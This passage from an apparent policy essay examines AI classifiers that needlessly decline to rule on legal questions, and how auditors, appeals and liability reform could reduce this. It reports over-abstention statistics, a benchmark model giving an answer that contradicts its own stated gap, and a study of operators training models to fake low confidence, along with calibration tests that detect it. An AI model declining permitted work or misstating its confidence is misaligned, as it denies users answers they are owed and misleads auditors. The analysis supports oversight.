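In the top row, the classifier would have been right on 28 of 32 queries, or 87.5%, counting any ruling on an unanswerable query as wrong. That is above society's threshold of 75% in the earlier invented example, so the operator should lower its own threshold to 90%. It should not lower it further, because in the middle row the classifier would have been right on only 5 of 28. The classifier could not pick out the ten answerable queries in the lower two rows, so the operator would need a better model or checker to answer those.

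Even the case for 90% is slightly uncertain, because the interval for 28 out of 32 is 72% to 95%, which includes values below 75%. The next review should take more cases from that row.

### What ordinary records leave out

Without shadow rulings, an operator's records do not show how the classifier would have ruled on the queries it declined, so an auditor cannot check whether it would have been right. The auditor also cannot assume that it would have been right as often on those queries as on the ones it answered, because it probably answered the easier ones.

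*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) illustrates this with two imaginary systems. Each receives 50 easy queries and 50 hard ones, answers all the easy ones correctly and abstains on 40 of the hard ones. On hard queries, system A is right 80% of the time and system B 60%.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers among those given | 58 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
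| Right answers if it had answered everything | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The visible records differ by about 3 percentage points, although the systems differ by 10. If both had abstained on all 50 hard queries, their records would have been identical.

Choe and colleagues treat abstentions as missing data, much as a pollster treats people who do not reply. System A answered 10 of its 50 hard queries, so each answer can represent five queries. Eight of the 10 were right, which suggests that it would get 40 of the 50 right. Adding the 50 right answers on easy queries brings the estimated total to 90.

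Real queries do not fall into two neat groups. The method therefore makes two estimates for each query from similar ones: the chance e that the system would answer it, and the chance m that its answer would be right. The estimated accuracy is the average over all queries of

m + (a / e) × (s − m)

where a is 1 if the system answered and 0 if it abstained, and s is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. For a declined query, only m remains. For an answered one, the second term corrects m using the actual result, with more weight for the kinds of query that the system rarely answers. The bias depends on the error in m multiplied by the error in e, so it can be small even when both estimates are somewhat inaccurate.

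Choe and colleagues tested this on simulated data, using 95% intervals, which should miss the true value 5% of the time. With flexible statistical models for e and m, the combined method's intervals missed it 5% of the time, while intervals based on m alone missed it at least 64% of the time. With simple linear models, however, the combined method's intervals missed it every time.

The test queries must not have been part of the system's training data. More importantly, the system must sometimes answer every kind of query. A fixed threshold breaks this condition because the system never answers anything below it. Choe and colleagues ran one test on image classifiers in which two systems used fixed thresholds, and the method still gave the right result. They attribute this to chance, since the two systems happened to abstain on similar images and would have scored similarly on them.

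They also warn that vendors can use abstention to limit their liability artificially. They cite a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that, by their account, found 16 incidents in which the system handed control back to the driver seconds before a crash, which made its safety record look better. They therefore propose that regulators require vendors to reveal an agreed share of withheld answers to evaluators. A share of 5% would provide about 200 of the 4,000 shadow rulings, enough for the review above. An auditor who already receives a random sample of shadow rulings from the operator does not need the statistical method. The method is more useful to an outsider who can only send test queries, but then the service has to answer some doubtful queries, chosen at random.

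Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, call that condition impractical for systems that pass hard cases to a person. They describe two alternatives. If the model's withheld answers are available, the auditor can compare them with the person's answers to the same cases. Otherwise, the auditor can compare cases just on either side of the threshold, which should be about equally hard. If the classifier is right on 94% of the queries it only just answers, and lawyers are right on 94% of those it only just declines, sending the borderline queries to lawyers takes up their time without improving accuracy.

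The direct comparison was more informative in the experiments. Passing chest X-rays to a person improved accuracy by up to 26 percentage points for male patients. The gain for female patients was smaller and not statistically significant, so an auditor should look at groups of users separately. The threshold comparison gave many statistically insignificant results on real data, partly because the test sets were small. It also covers only borderline cases, so it could help an operator decide whether to lower the threshold slightly, but it would give no information about a subject the classifier always declines.

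### Checking whether a question was answerable

Operators may also behave differently if they know a review is coming. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) offers some support for this with an economic model of advice, in which an expert wants to look competent. A competent expert learns the answer to any answerable question but nothing about an unanswerable one, while an incompetent expert never learns anything. The client hears the advice, may check it later, and then judges how likely the expert is to be competent.

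Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all experts are competent, 40% of questions are answerable, and each question has two equally likely answers. Suppose also that experts usually admit when they do not know. An expert who says "I don't know" is then either competent and facing an unanswerable question (30% of all cases) or incompetent (50% of all cases). The client will therefore put the chance that the expert is competent at 30/80, or 37.5%.

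If the client checks only whether answers were right, an expert who does not know the answer does better by guessing. A lucky guess makes the client certain that the expert is competent, while a wrong one shows only that the expert did not know, which is no worse than admitting it. On average, a guess leaves the client's estimate of the chance that the expert is competent at about 69%, so no expert will admit ignorance.

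Now suppose the client also checks whether the question was answerable. Saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable question leaves the expert's reputation at 50%, because nobody could have known the answer. Saying it to an answerable question reveals incompetence, and so does guessing at an unanswerable one. A competent expert who faces an unanswerable question will therefore say "I don't know". An incompetent expert can't tell which kind of question it is, but can expect a reputation of 0.6 × 50% = 30% from admitting ignorance and only 0.4 × 0.5 × 100% = 20% from guessing. If 60% of questions were answerable, these two figures would be reversed and incompetent experts would sometimes guess, but competent ones would still be honest.

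Checking whether a question can be answered is not enough if experts care only about their reputation. Competent experts would admit when a question was unanswerable, but the client would learn nothing from their other answers. The client must also check some answers, or the experts must care at least slightly about the client's decision. All of this is theory that Backus and Little did not test on real experts.

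Their experts say "I don't know" too seldom, whereas a defensive operator's classifier says "no ruling" too often. Applying the model to needless abstention therefore extends their result. The extension is plausible because, in their model, saying "I don't know" to an answerable question already counts against the expert. For a classifier, checking answerability would separate four outcomes:

| | Answerable query | Unanswerable query |
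|---|---|---|
| Classifier ruled | Right or wrong ruling | Should have abstained |
| Classifier abstained | Needless abstention | Justified abstention |

Someone who checks only the rulings cannot tell needless abstentions from justified ones, so an operator can hide the first among the second.

Operators also differ from these experts in that they fear lawsuits as well as looking incompetent. A review will change their behaviour only if its findings cost them enough. If reviewers looked at 5% of abstentions, each needless one they found would have to cost the operator 46 units to match the average effect of the earlier fee of 2.30 units per abstention. Bad publicity might cost a well-known operator that much, but an obscure one might need a fine or the threat of losing a contract. Unlike the fee, this penalty would not apply to justified abstentions.

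### Ruling too often and too seldom

An operator could cut its over-abstention to zero by ruling on everything, so the review also has to measure how often the system rules when it should have abstained. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures both mistakes in AI agents that examine hospital records. Each of the 750 cases contains a question, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. The agent can answer "yes" or "no", or reply that data are missing or that the evidence is medically ambiguous.

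The test's over-commitment rate is the share of undecidable cases on which the agent answered "yes" or "no". Its over-abstention rate is the share of decidable cases on which the agent declined to give either answer. All 16 systems had a higher over-commitment rate (21.3% to 55.3%) than over-abstention rate (7.3% to 16.5%).

These agents did not face an operator's incentives, so the result does not show how common defensive abstention is. It does support an operator's argument that a high threshold may correct a real tendency to decide too much. The over-commitment and over-abstention rates also have to be reported together because a system can do badly on both. GPT-5.6 Luna over-committed on 39.3% of undecidable cases and had the highest over-abstention rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest over-commitment rate, and its over-abstention rate of 11.2% was still lower than GPT-5.6 Luna's.

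The over-abstention rate here is a share of answerable queries, whereas the 20% in the earlier sample was a share of declined queries. Suppose the classifier that declined 4,000 queries also gave 6,000 rulings, 100 of them on unanswerable queries. It declined about 800 of the 6,700 answerable queries it received, so its over-abstention rate is 12% by Chatrath and colleagues' definition. Its over-commitment rate is 100 out of 3,300 unanswerable queries, or 3%. An operator could truthfully advertise 12% while a critic quoted 20%, so the auditor should publish the raw counts.

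The study also gives a reason not to trust a model's reason codes. When systems replied that data were missing, they were right only 46% to 67% of the time. In one case, the patient had never had the test needed to confirm or rule out an infection. Three systems correctly replied that data were missing, but none met any of the clinicians' criteria for a sound investigation. GPT-5.6 Sol did point out the gap but still answered "no". An auditor should therefore check both whether an abstention was justified and whether its stated reason was the real one.

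### When an operator fakes uncertainty

The review relies on the classifier's stated confidence, which a dishonest operator could manipulate. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) trained models to give low confidence on chosen cases while still ranking the right answer first. An ordinary confidence threshold rejects those cases, and the operator can blame the model's uncertainty. A lender could use this to avoid serving one group of applicants without formally turning them down. An operator that feared lawsuits over health data could avoid answering health data queries in the same way.

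A test of accuracy alone will not find the manipulation, but a test of calibration can. The auditor groups test cases by stated confidence and checks how often the answers in each group are right. If a model claims to be 20% sure and is right 80% of the time, something is wrong with its confidence. Rabanser and colleagues tried this on several sets of data:

| Cases with faked uncertainty | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap between confidence and accuracy in the affected range |
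|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of willow trees | 92% | 92% | 58 points |
| Faces of white men | 62% | 62% | 33 points |
| Home-improvement loans for under-35s with low credit scores | 94% | 94% | 11 points |
| Incomes of married people in professional jobs | 76% | 76% | 9 points |

An operator might show the auditor a well-calibrated model and use another with customers, or make up the results. Rabanser and colleagues address this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The operator commits to one model and proves that this model's calibration error on the auditor's test cases is within an agreed limit. The auditor learns whether the model passed but nothing about how it works.

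The proofs took less than a second per test case for the loan and income models. Rabanser and colleagues estimated 333 seconds per case for the face model, so 200 cases would take more than 18 hours. Language models are hundreds or thousands of times larger, so such proofs may not be practical for them yet.

The test also detects nothing unless the auditor's cases include the affected subject. Detection became less reliable as Rabanser and colleagues removed those cases from the test set. Poor calibration can have innocent causes, so a failed test is a reason to investigate, not proof of fraud. The experiments show that an operator could fake uncertainty, but not that any operator has done so.

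More fundamentally, an operator can decline too many queries without faking anything. If its classifier accurately reports 94% confidence and the operator sets the threshold at 95%, the system declines the query and the calibration test shows no fault. The test also would not detect a list of excluded topics that runs outside the model. Calibration tests can therefore support a review of declined queries but not replace it.

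### Reviewers with reasons to be cautious

Reviewers may have the same bias as the operator they are checking, because marking a query as unanswerable is safer for them than endorsing a ruling that could prove wrong. If so, they would undercount the queries that the system wrongly declined to answer.

An auditor can measure this by adding queries that experts have already agreed are answerable. Suppose the reviewers judge only 35 of 50 such queries (70%) answerable, and never judge an unanswerable query answerable. The 20% they found in the main sample then corresponds to a true rate of about 29%, or about 1,140 of the 4,000 declined queries. This estimate holds only if the added queries are about as hard as the real ones. Keeping reviewers' names confidential and assuring them that no agent will act on their answers would also help.

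Reviewers can also be too eager to find fault, especially if they work for a critic of the operator, so the auditor should include some queries that experts consider unanswerable. An operator that chose and paid its own reviewers could press them to be lenient. Scurich and Albright quote the president of a company that sells proficiency tests to forensic laboratories as acknowledging similar commercial pressure to make the tests easier. A trade association or regulator should therefore appoint the reviewers.

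Even impartial reviewers need a rule for what counts as answerable. In a 2023 test by that company, about 280 firearms examiners compared bullets with others fired from a known gun. For one bullet, which came from a different gun, 88 examiners correctly ruled out a match, 57 wrongly reported one and 135 answered "inconclusive". The error rate is 20% if inconclusive answers count as right, 69% if they count as wrong and 39% if they are left out. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* notes that researchers have calculated such rates in more than one of these ways.

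The 88 correct answers suggest that the question was answerable, but some of the examiners who gave them may have guessed. A professional committee later found that some examiners who wrongly reported a match had misunderstood their laboratory's policy on inconclusive results and guessed. The auditor of an advisory classifier could count a query as answerable only if two reviewers independently reached the same ruling for the same reason. The auditor should set this rule before looking at any cases.

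### Appeals by agents

Reviewing random samples of abstentions helps only future users. An agent that needs an answer today could appeal, for example by supplying the missing fact or pointing to a clause that the classifier seems to have overlooked. A larger model or a person would then reconsider the question. The appeal should end in a ruling or a more specific reason for declining.

An agent can write an appeal in seconds, so some agents might appeal every refusal. A small deposit, refunded if the appeal succeeds, would discourage this without deterring agents that have a good case. When an appeal succeeds, the operator should also reopen other declined queries that depend on the same point, since other agents may otherwise have to win the same argument separately.

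The success rate of appeals is a poor measure of over-abstention. If agents appeal against 400 of 4,000 abstentions and win 200 times, the success rate is 50%, but that is little guide to the other 3,600, because agents will mostly appeal when they have a strong case or a lot to gain. An agent that goes ahead by default when it gets no ruling has no reason to appeal, because a ruling might forbid its plan. Appeals will therefore come mainly from agents that hold back by default. Random samples of abstentions also include the cases that appeals will miss, in which an agent went ahead with a plan that a ruling would have forbidden.

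The operator's own staff are poorly placed to decide appeals because overturning an abstention makes the operator responsible for a new ruling, which is the same reason to avoid ruling in the first place. An independent panel would have less reason to avoid ruling, though its members may also worry about blame. Either way, the auditor should count the appeals that agents withdraw. A reviewer who hints that the answer will be "forbidden" could persuade an agent to drop its appeal, and the log would still show "no ruling".

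### Cost and confidentiality

A large operator can afford to review 200 cases. If two reviewers each spend half an hour on a case at $150 an hour, the review costs $30,000. A third opinion on a fifth of the cases adds $3,000. If each needless abstention costs a user $200 of a lawyer's time, the estimated 800 a year cost users $160,000. The review would therefore save users as much as it costs if it led the operator to avoid about a fifth of those abstentions. An operator that declines only 100 queries a year could not justify the expense, but several small operators could share a panel of reviewers.

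AI systems could do some of the reviewing. Chatrath and colleagues had three of them judge every hospital case using detailed criteria that clinicians had approved. All three gave the same verdict in 74% of the cases, and clinicians who checked 46 of these agreed with every verdict. When the vote was two to one, clinicians agreed with the majority in 18 of 24 cases. People could therefore concentrate on the disputed cases and spot-check a few of the others. But the clinicians read the systems' reports before deciding, which may have influenced them, and reviewing systems may make the same mistakes as the classifier. Some disputes would also remain, since two clinicians who reviewed the same cases gave the same verdict only 80% of the time.

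Queries can contain customers' addresses, medical details and business plans, and users may not want outsiders to read them. The auditor can remove names, require reviewers to sign confidentiality agreements and publish only totals. The clinicians in the hospital study had to complete training and accept a data-use agreement even though the records contained no names. But if the auditor removes too much, such as the country where the retailer's customers live, a reviewer may wrongly conclude that nobody could have answered the query. Zero-knowledge proofs, which hide the operator's model from the auditor, don't hide customers' data from the people who read the queries.

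Operators may also resist keeping shadow rulings unless a contract or regulator requires it, because a claimant could try to use them as evidence. This risk remains even if, as Palomba and colleagues suggest, releasing withheld answers might not be legally binding, since they are not the system's actual output. Suppose the log records that the classifier was 93% sure a plan was forbidden, but the operator sent "no ruling" and the agent went ahead and exposed its customers' addresses. The customers' lawyers could argue that the operator had reason to expect the harm and gave no warning.

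## Making honest rulings safer to give

Fees and quotas make abstaining more expensive for an operator. A government could instead reduce the penalties for honest mistakes. In the invented example, this leads to the same rulings as the best fee or quota, and the operator makes a profit instead of a large loss. But wrong rulings still do harm, which someone other than the operator then has to bear.

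### How much cheaper an error must be

The operator in the example gains 0.2 units from a right ruling and loses 10 from a wrong one and 0.05 from an abstention. To find the loss L that would give it society's threshold of 0.75, solve

(L − 0.05) / (L + 0.2) = 0.75

The answer is L = 0.8. On the original 1,000 queries, the operator then gives 864 right rulings and 56 wrong ones and declines 80 queries, so its result is

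(864 × 0.2) − (56 × 0.8) − (80 × 0.05) = 172.8 − 44.8 − 4 = 124

When the operator chose freely under full liability, its result was −22. It fell to −391 under the 8% quota and −575 under the fee, although society got 544 units in both cases, the same as it does with lower liability for errors. Lower liability also works on the harder queries that followed the new privacy law, where society gets 250 units, the best possible result, and the operator gets 75.

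The cut in the operator's loss, L, has to be very large. The operator starts answering the queries at 0.90 confidence only when L falls to 2.3, and those at 0.80 only when it falls to 1.05, so a law that cut L from 10 units to 2.5 would change nothing. If L falls below about 0.43, the operator also answers the queries at 0.60, and if L is zero, the operator never abstains. Complete immunity would therefore have the same effect as a ban on abstentions, which left society worse off on the harder queries than no rule at all.

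A legislature also controls only part of L. If 3 of the 10 units come from bad publicity, complete legal immunity still leaves the threshold at about 0.92, and the operator keeps declining the queries at 0.90. If publicity accounts for only 1 unit, immunity lowers the threshold to 0.79, which is nearly right.

### Who bears the loss

With L at 0.8, the 56 wrong rulings do 280 units of harm and the operator bears about 45 of them. That leaves 235 units for other people. Who they are depends on the kind of protection:

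| Protection | Who bears the loss from a wrong "permitted" | Effect on the operator's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity for good-faith rulings | The retailer and its customers | Falls, perhaps too far |
| Protection for a retailer that relied on a ruling | Customers, or the public if a regulator gives up a fine | Falls only if the retailer would have sued the operator |
| Cap on damages | The operator up to the cap, those harmed above it | Depends on the cap |
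| Insurance | All insured operators, through their premiums | Hardly changes if premiums follow claims |
| Compensation fund | Everyone who pays into it | Falls if the fund replaces the operator's liability |

Immunity for good-faith rulings would still let people sue an operator that knew its classifier was misreading a law and left it running. Good faith has to describe the operator's conduct, because it is unclear what the term would mean for software.

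Reliance protection helps the agent's owner. If the classifier wrongly answers "permitted" and the retailer sends the addresses, the privacy regulator cannot fine the retailer. The regulator or a legislature would have to grant this protection, because a private operator cannot promise it for them. It should apply only if the agent disclosed all the relevant facts. Otherwise an agent could leave out the note about when customers are home, and the retailer would still be protected.

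Many US states cap what injured patients can recover for pain and suffering. Such a cap would do little for most operators, because their mistakes mainly cause financial loss. They would need a cap on total damages for each ruling. A single cap on each mistake, however many agents it affected, would be dangerous, because an operator that had reached the cap would have no financial reason to correct the mistake quickly.

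Insurance makes losses more predictable but doesn't remove them. Suppose the operator pays the first 0.8 units for each wrong ruling and an insurer pays the other 9.2. The threshold is right, but the insurer pays out 515 units. If the insurer recovers that amount through a flat premium, the operator's result is −391, the same as under the quota. If the premium rises with each claim, the operator again loses about 10 units per error and will abstain as before.

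A compensation fund avoids this if users pay for it. A charge of about 0.24 units on every query, whether or not it receives a ruling, would cover the missing 235 units without affecting the operator's threshold. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reports that some US states run funds that give doctors extra malpractice cover, though these funds charge the doctors.

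### Patients who could not sue

Most of the evidence on whether less liability leads to fewer defensive decisions comes from medicine. Doctors can protect themselves by avoiding risky procedures, much as a classifier avoids a difficult ruling, or by ordering unnecessary tests, which is more like a classifier that keeps asking for needless facts.

The best-known study, *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019), used records from the US Military Health System for 2003 to 2013. During that period, active-duty personnel could not sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but their family members could sue over treatment in the same hospitals. Any patient could sue over treatment in a civilian hospital.

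Frakes and Gruber compared on-base with off-base care for active-duty patients, then made the same comparison for other patients to account for general differences between military and civilian hospitals. Patients might still have chosen their hospital for reasons that affected their treatment, so the study also used closures of base hospitals (its appendix lists 15), which pushed people into civilian care. A closure made nearby patients 23% less likely to receive inpatient care at a military hospital, and active-duty patients' treatment in the affected areas became roughly 3% to 4% more intensive relative to other patients' treatment.

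Doctors' immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by about 5%. Patients who could not sue had 22% less diagnostic testing, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018).

Frakes and Gruber looked at deaths, unplanned readmissions and safety incidents, and found no measurable harm to patients' health. But they call their evidence on immunity "suggestive", and according to NBER's summary, the health results are not conclusive. Active-duty patients are also healthier than most. Only 0.47% of the patients in the main sample died within 90 days, so the study is a poor guide to what would happen to frail people.

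Fear of lawsuits can also make doctors do less, which is closer to abstention. In a later study of about a million births in military families, Frakes and Gruber found that doctors performed about 4% more caesarean sections when they had immunity. In MIT News' *Moving beyond "defensive medicine"*, Gruber explains that doctors who worry about "errors of commission" may treat patients less. The extra operations were not necessarily an improvement, because doctors in effect earn more from caesareans, and fear of lawsuits may have been keeping them from performing too many.

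Damage caps have had less consistent effects than complete immunity. In a review supported by a hospital association, Courtemanche and Garuccio examined more than 100 pieces of evidence. They conclude that caps on damages for pain and suffering generally reduced the use of health care without making patients worse off, but that the results for tests and childbirth were mixed. For intensive childbirth procedures, they count ten findings that use fell after legal reforms, ten that it rose and 30 with no clear effect.

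Their findings on the number of doctors may be more relevant to classifiers. Several studies found that caps attracted doctors to a state or kept them there, although others found no effect. One study found an increase only in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits. Operators might similarly allow rulings again in no-ruling areas if errors there became less expensive.

### From doctors to software

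Doctors often know little about the law that applies to them. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial in the medical journal JAMA, describes them as unresponsive to actual differences in liability. An operator might respond more strongly, because it has lawyers and can lower a filter's threshold for every query on the day a new law takes effect. Doctors also see their patients, have ethical reasons to help them, and can be sued for doing too little. An operator whose system declines to rule may face neither the ethical nor the legal pressure.

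Law is only one source of caution in either field. *Defensive healthcare practice* warns that legal reform alone may have limited effect if workplace culture and regulation still encourage defensive decisions. A classifier's managers might keep a high threshold simply because nobody at the company has ever lost a job over an abstention.

Company forecasts are a closer parallel than medicine, because a company can avoid being wrong by not publishing any. In 1995 Congress gave companies a safe harbour from lawsuits over certain forecasts that turn out to be wrong. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information*, studied 523 computer and drug companies. After the law passed, more of them issued forecasts of earnings and sales, and the average number of forecasts rose. But an early report by SEC staff found that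 companies had so far been reluctant to disclose much more. The staff may have looked too soon, or computer and drug companies may have been unusually responsive to the law.

Credit rating agencies offer a test of the opposite change, because the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 significantly increased their liability, as *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Tang and Palia, 2014) explains. The agencies then gave companies' bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings. *The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies' Reliance* (2022) found that the agencies also waited for more quarters of good financial results before raising a rating, which is much like raising a confidence threshold.

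The agencies could not easily decline to rate a bond they already covered, so they moved towards the answer less likely to get them into trouble. For a classifier, that answer would often be "forbidden". A law that lowers an operator's liability for wrong permissions might therefore reduce needless prohibitions as well as abstentions.

### Would protected operators take less care?

The main objection to protection is that an operator with less to lose will spend less on accuracy. Suppose a better model costs 50 units and would turn half of the wrong rulings into right ones. Under full liability, the operator makes 12 errors. Correcting 6 of them would gain it 10.2 units each, or about 61 in total, so it would buy the model. With L at 0.8, it makes 56 errors, and correcting 28 of them would gain it only 1 unit each, or 28 in total. It would not buy the model, even though society would gain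 168 units.

L must therefore be 0.8 for the operator to rule on the right queries, but 5.8 for the operator to value each correction as much as society does.

Some evidence suggests that hospitals have taken less care when they faced less liability. Zabinski and Black, in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, found that some non-fatal safety problems became more common in states that capped damages. An earlier version of the study, described in Jotwell, compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 that did not. Avoidable injuries rose by 10% to 15%, but deaths did not noticeably rise. The increase in injuries was gradual, so studies that covered only the first years after a reform could have missed it.

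By contrast, *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and found that most showed no link between liability and the quality of care. Of 20 studies of deaths outside childbirth, 15 found no link and five found limited evidence of one. According to the JAMA editorial, the review may have hidden real effects by combining subtle legal changes with other measures of liability.

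Dimitrov and colleagues found no evidence that greater liability made credit ratings more accurate, so their study also gives the objection less support than one might expect. Even so, weakening liability may be more dangerous for software than for hospitals. Only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, according to Jotwell, and a doctor's insurance premium seldom depends on the doctor's own record. Malpractice law may give doctors so little financial reason to be careful that weakening it hardly matters. An operator that now expects to pay for most of its errors would lose a much stronger incentive.

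### Protection with conditions

A common reply is that operators should be protected only if they publish error rates, stay well calibrated and correct mistakes promptly. In the example, protection is worth about 146 units to the operator (the difference between 124 and −22), so the operator would buy the better model for 50 units if that were the only way to keep protection.

The effect of protection depends on its conditions. At society's threshold, 6.1% of the operator's rulings are wrong. If protection required an error rate below 5%, the operator could buy the better model or decline the 120 queries at 0.80. Declining them would bring the rate down to 4% and reduce the operator's result by only 6 units, so it would choose this option, and society would lose 36 units. An error limit therefore has to come with a minimum coverage, or the auditor has to measure errors on test queries that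 the classifier must answer.

Calibration is not enough either. A classifier that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a better model might have been right 90% of the time. Calibration is still worth requiring because it stops an operator from presenting guesses as near certainties.

A bill in the US Senate, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, would give AI developers conditional immunity for errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card (a technical description that includes performance figures) and the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and explain the product's known weaknesses to professionals. The immunity would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct.

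The bill requires developers to publish performance figures but sets no minimum accuracy or calibration, so a developer with poor results could still qualify. Its definition of "error" includes material omissions and failures to do what a product claims to do, so the bill might even protect an operator that promised to rule and then abstained. It would not cover an agent that acts on a ruling without a professional involved. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee.

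Developers would have 30 days to update their documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault. That is slow for a classifier. If it wrongly told 1,000 agents a day that the same action was permitted, 30,000 could act on that ruling before the deadline. Operators should instead have to stop giving a ruling as soon as they confirm it is wrong, and notify every agent that received it.

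Finally, the operator must be fairly sure in advance that it qualifies. Suppose it loses 0.8 units per error if a court accepts that it met the conditions and 10 if the court does not. A 3% chance of failing is enough to make it decline the queries at 0.80, and a 17% chance makes it decline those at 0.90 as well. A vague condition such as "reasonable accuracy" could therefore bring back most of the abstentions that protection was meant to prevent. It would be better for an auditor to certify the classifier for a fixed period, and for courts to accept the certificate as proof unless the operator had deceived the auditor.

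### Answers with a stated confidence

An operator that will not rule can still give an agent some information. American tax lawyers do this with graded opinions. They may write that a tax position "will" succeed, "should" succeed, or is "more likely than not" to succeed (a chance above 50%). Weaker grades include "substantial authority" and "reasonable basis", and lawyers do not fully agree on what percentages these mean.

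Clients can act on such grades partly because the penalty rules use some of them. A taxpayer who had substantial authority for a position can generally avoid the penalty for substantially understating tax, even if a court later rejects the position. The taxpayer still owes the tax and interest.

An agent could use a percentage much as it uses its own estimates, and a plain "no ruling" would not help with decisions like the following. Suppose the classifier gives a plan a 75% chance of being permitted. If the plan is to send the delivery details, which could earn the retailer $1,000 or cost it $4,000, the expected value is −$250 and the agent should hold back. But if the plan is to place an order that could also earn $1,000 and could be cancelled for $200, the expected value is $700 and the agent should place it.

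In the example of 1,000 queries, graded answers could recover all 216 units that defensive abstention loses. For each of the 400 declined queries, the operator would give its leading answer and its confidence in that answer, and agents would follow the answer whenever the confidence was at least 75%. This assumes that the classifier is well calibrated and that agents weigh gains and losses as society does. A retailer that ignores the harm to its customers would go ahead too often.

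The operator would also face less risk, because one bad outcome does not prove that a 75% estimate was wrong. The risk would pass to the retailer, which would have to defend acting despite a one-in-four chance of breaking the law. A regulator could reduce that risk by borrowing from the tax rules and promising not to fine anyone who acted on, say, a 90% estimate from a certified classifier.

Language models may not use these percentages well, since the models Moon tested barely followed a threshold even when the prompt stated how likely each answer was to be right. A retailer should therefore set a threshold in advance and use ordinary code to compare the classifier's figure with it, rather than leave the comparison to the agent.

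Graded answers also do less than rulings to settle disputes with critics, who can point to a 25% chance that a plan is forbidden. And an operator could give almost every plan the same middling grade. If 70% of all plans are permitted, a classifier that always answers "70%" is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help users tell which plans are permitted. An auditor should therefore check that permitted plans get higher grades than forbidden ones.

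### Rulings on part of a question

Often only one part of a question is difficult. Suppose the furniture retailer's plan is lawful only if its privacy notice covers the supplier, the contract limits how the supplier uses the data, and the supplier may store the data abroad. The classifier is 98% sure that each of the first two conditions holds and 85% sure of the third. If the three are independent, the chance that the plan is permitted is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.85, or about 82%. An operator with a threshold of 97.5% would decline the whole question, but it could rule on the first two parts and leave only the third to a lawyer.

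The US tax authority has recently returned to this approach for some company reorganisations and spin-offs, in which a company separates part of its business. Its policy has changed repeatedly, as the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2026-21* (2026) recounts:

| Year | Policy on these transactions |
|---|---|
| 2001 | No ruling on many of them unless they raised a significant issue, in which case the IRS ruled on the whole transaction |
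| 2009 | Trial of rulings on single issues in spin-offs |
| 2013 | Rulings only on significant issues |
| 2017 | Trial of rulings on the general tax consequences of spin-offs |
| 2024 | End of rulings on single significant issues |
| 2026 | Return of those rulings, alongside rulings on whole transactions |

The new programme covers requests that the IRS receives after May 5, 2026. *IRS Reinstates 'Significant Issue' Letter Rulings for § 355 Spin-Offs and Reorganizations* (Skinner and McElroy, 2026) notes that the programme also follows the withdrawal of proposed regulations on spin-offs in September 2025. The IRS had heard complaints about how long rulings took and how much they had to cover, and expects the change to save staff time and make rulings more available. It does not mention fear of blame, and it is too early to know how many more rulings companies will get.

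A company must ask about a specific legal issue that affects how the transaction is taxed. It must put the question as narrowly as possible and explain why existing law doesn't answer it. The company must also state that, to the best of its knowledge, the transaction meets the other requirements. The IRS then rules on that issue and states that it expresses no opinion on the rest.

This makes the ruling conditional in practice. If the company is wrong about another requirement, a favourable answer on the one issue will not save the transaction. The IRS uses a similar method when a transaction includes a question from its no-rule list. The taxpayer states what it believes the answer is, and the IRS can rule on the rest without considering whether that is correct. If the excluded question matters too much, the IRS may still refuse to rule.

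An agent can act at once on a partial "forbidden" if the condition is essential, because failing it rules out the plan. A partial "permitted" still leaves other conditions to check. Even if a lawyer approves the storage abroad, the chance that the classifier's other two rulings are both right is 96%, slightly lower than for either one alone. The classifier should list the open questions, and the agent's software should keep the plan marked "no ruling" until someone settles them all.

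Agents could also misuse partial rulings by splitting up a plan. The classifier might permit a supplier to receive customers' addresses and, in a separate ruling, a list of delivery times, even though the two together reveal which homes are empty during the day. The IRS guards against a similar tactic by requiring a description of the whole transaction and by reserving the right to rule on other parts of it, including against the taxpayer. An operator could likewise require the agent to submit its full plan even when it wants a ruling on only one part.
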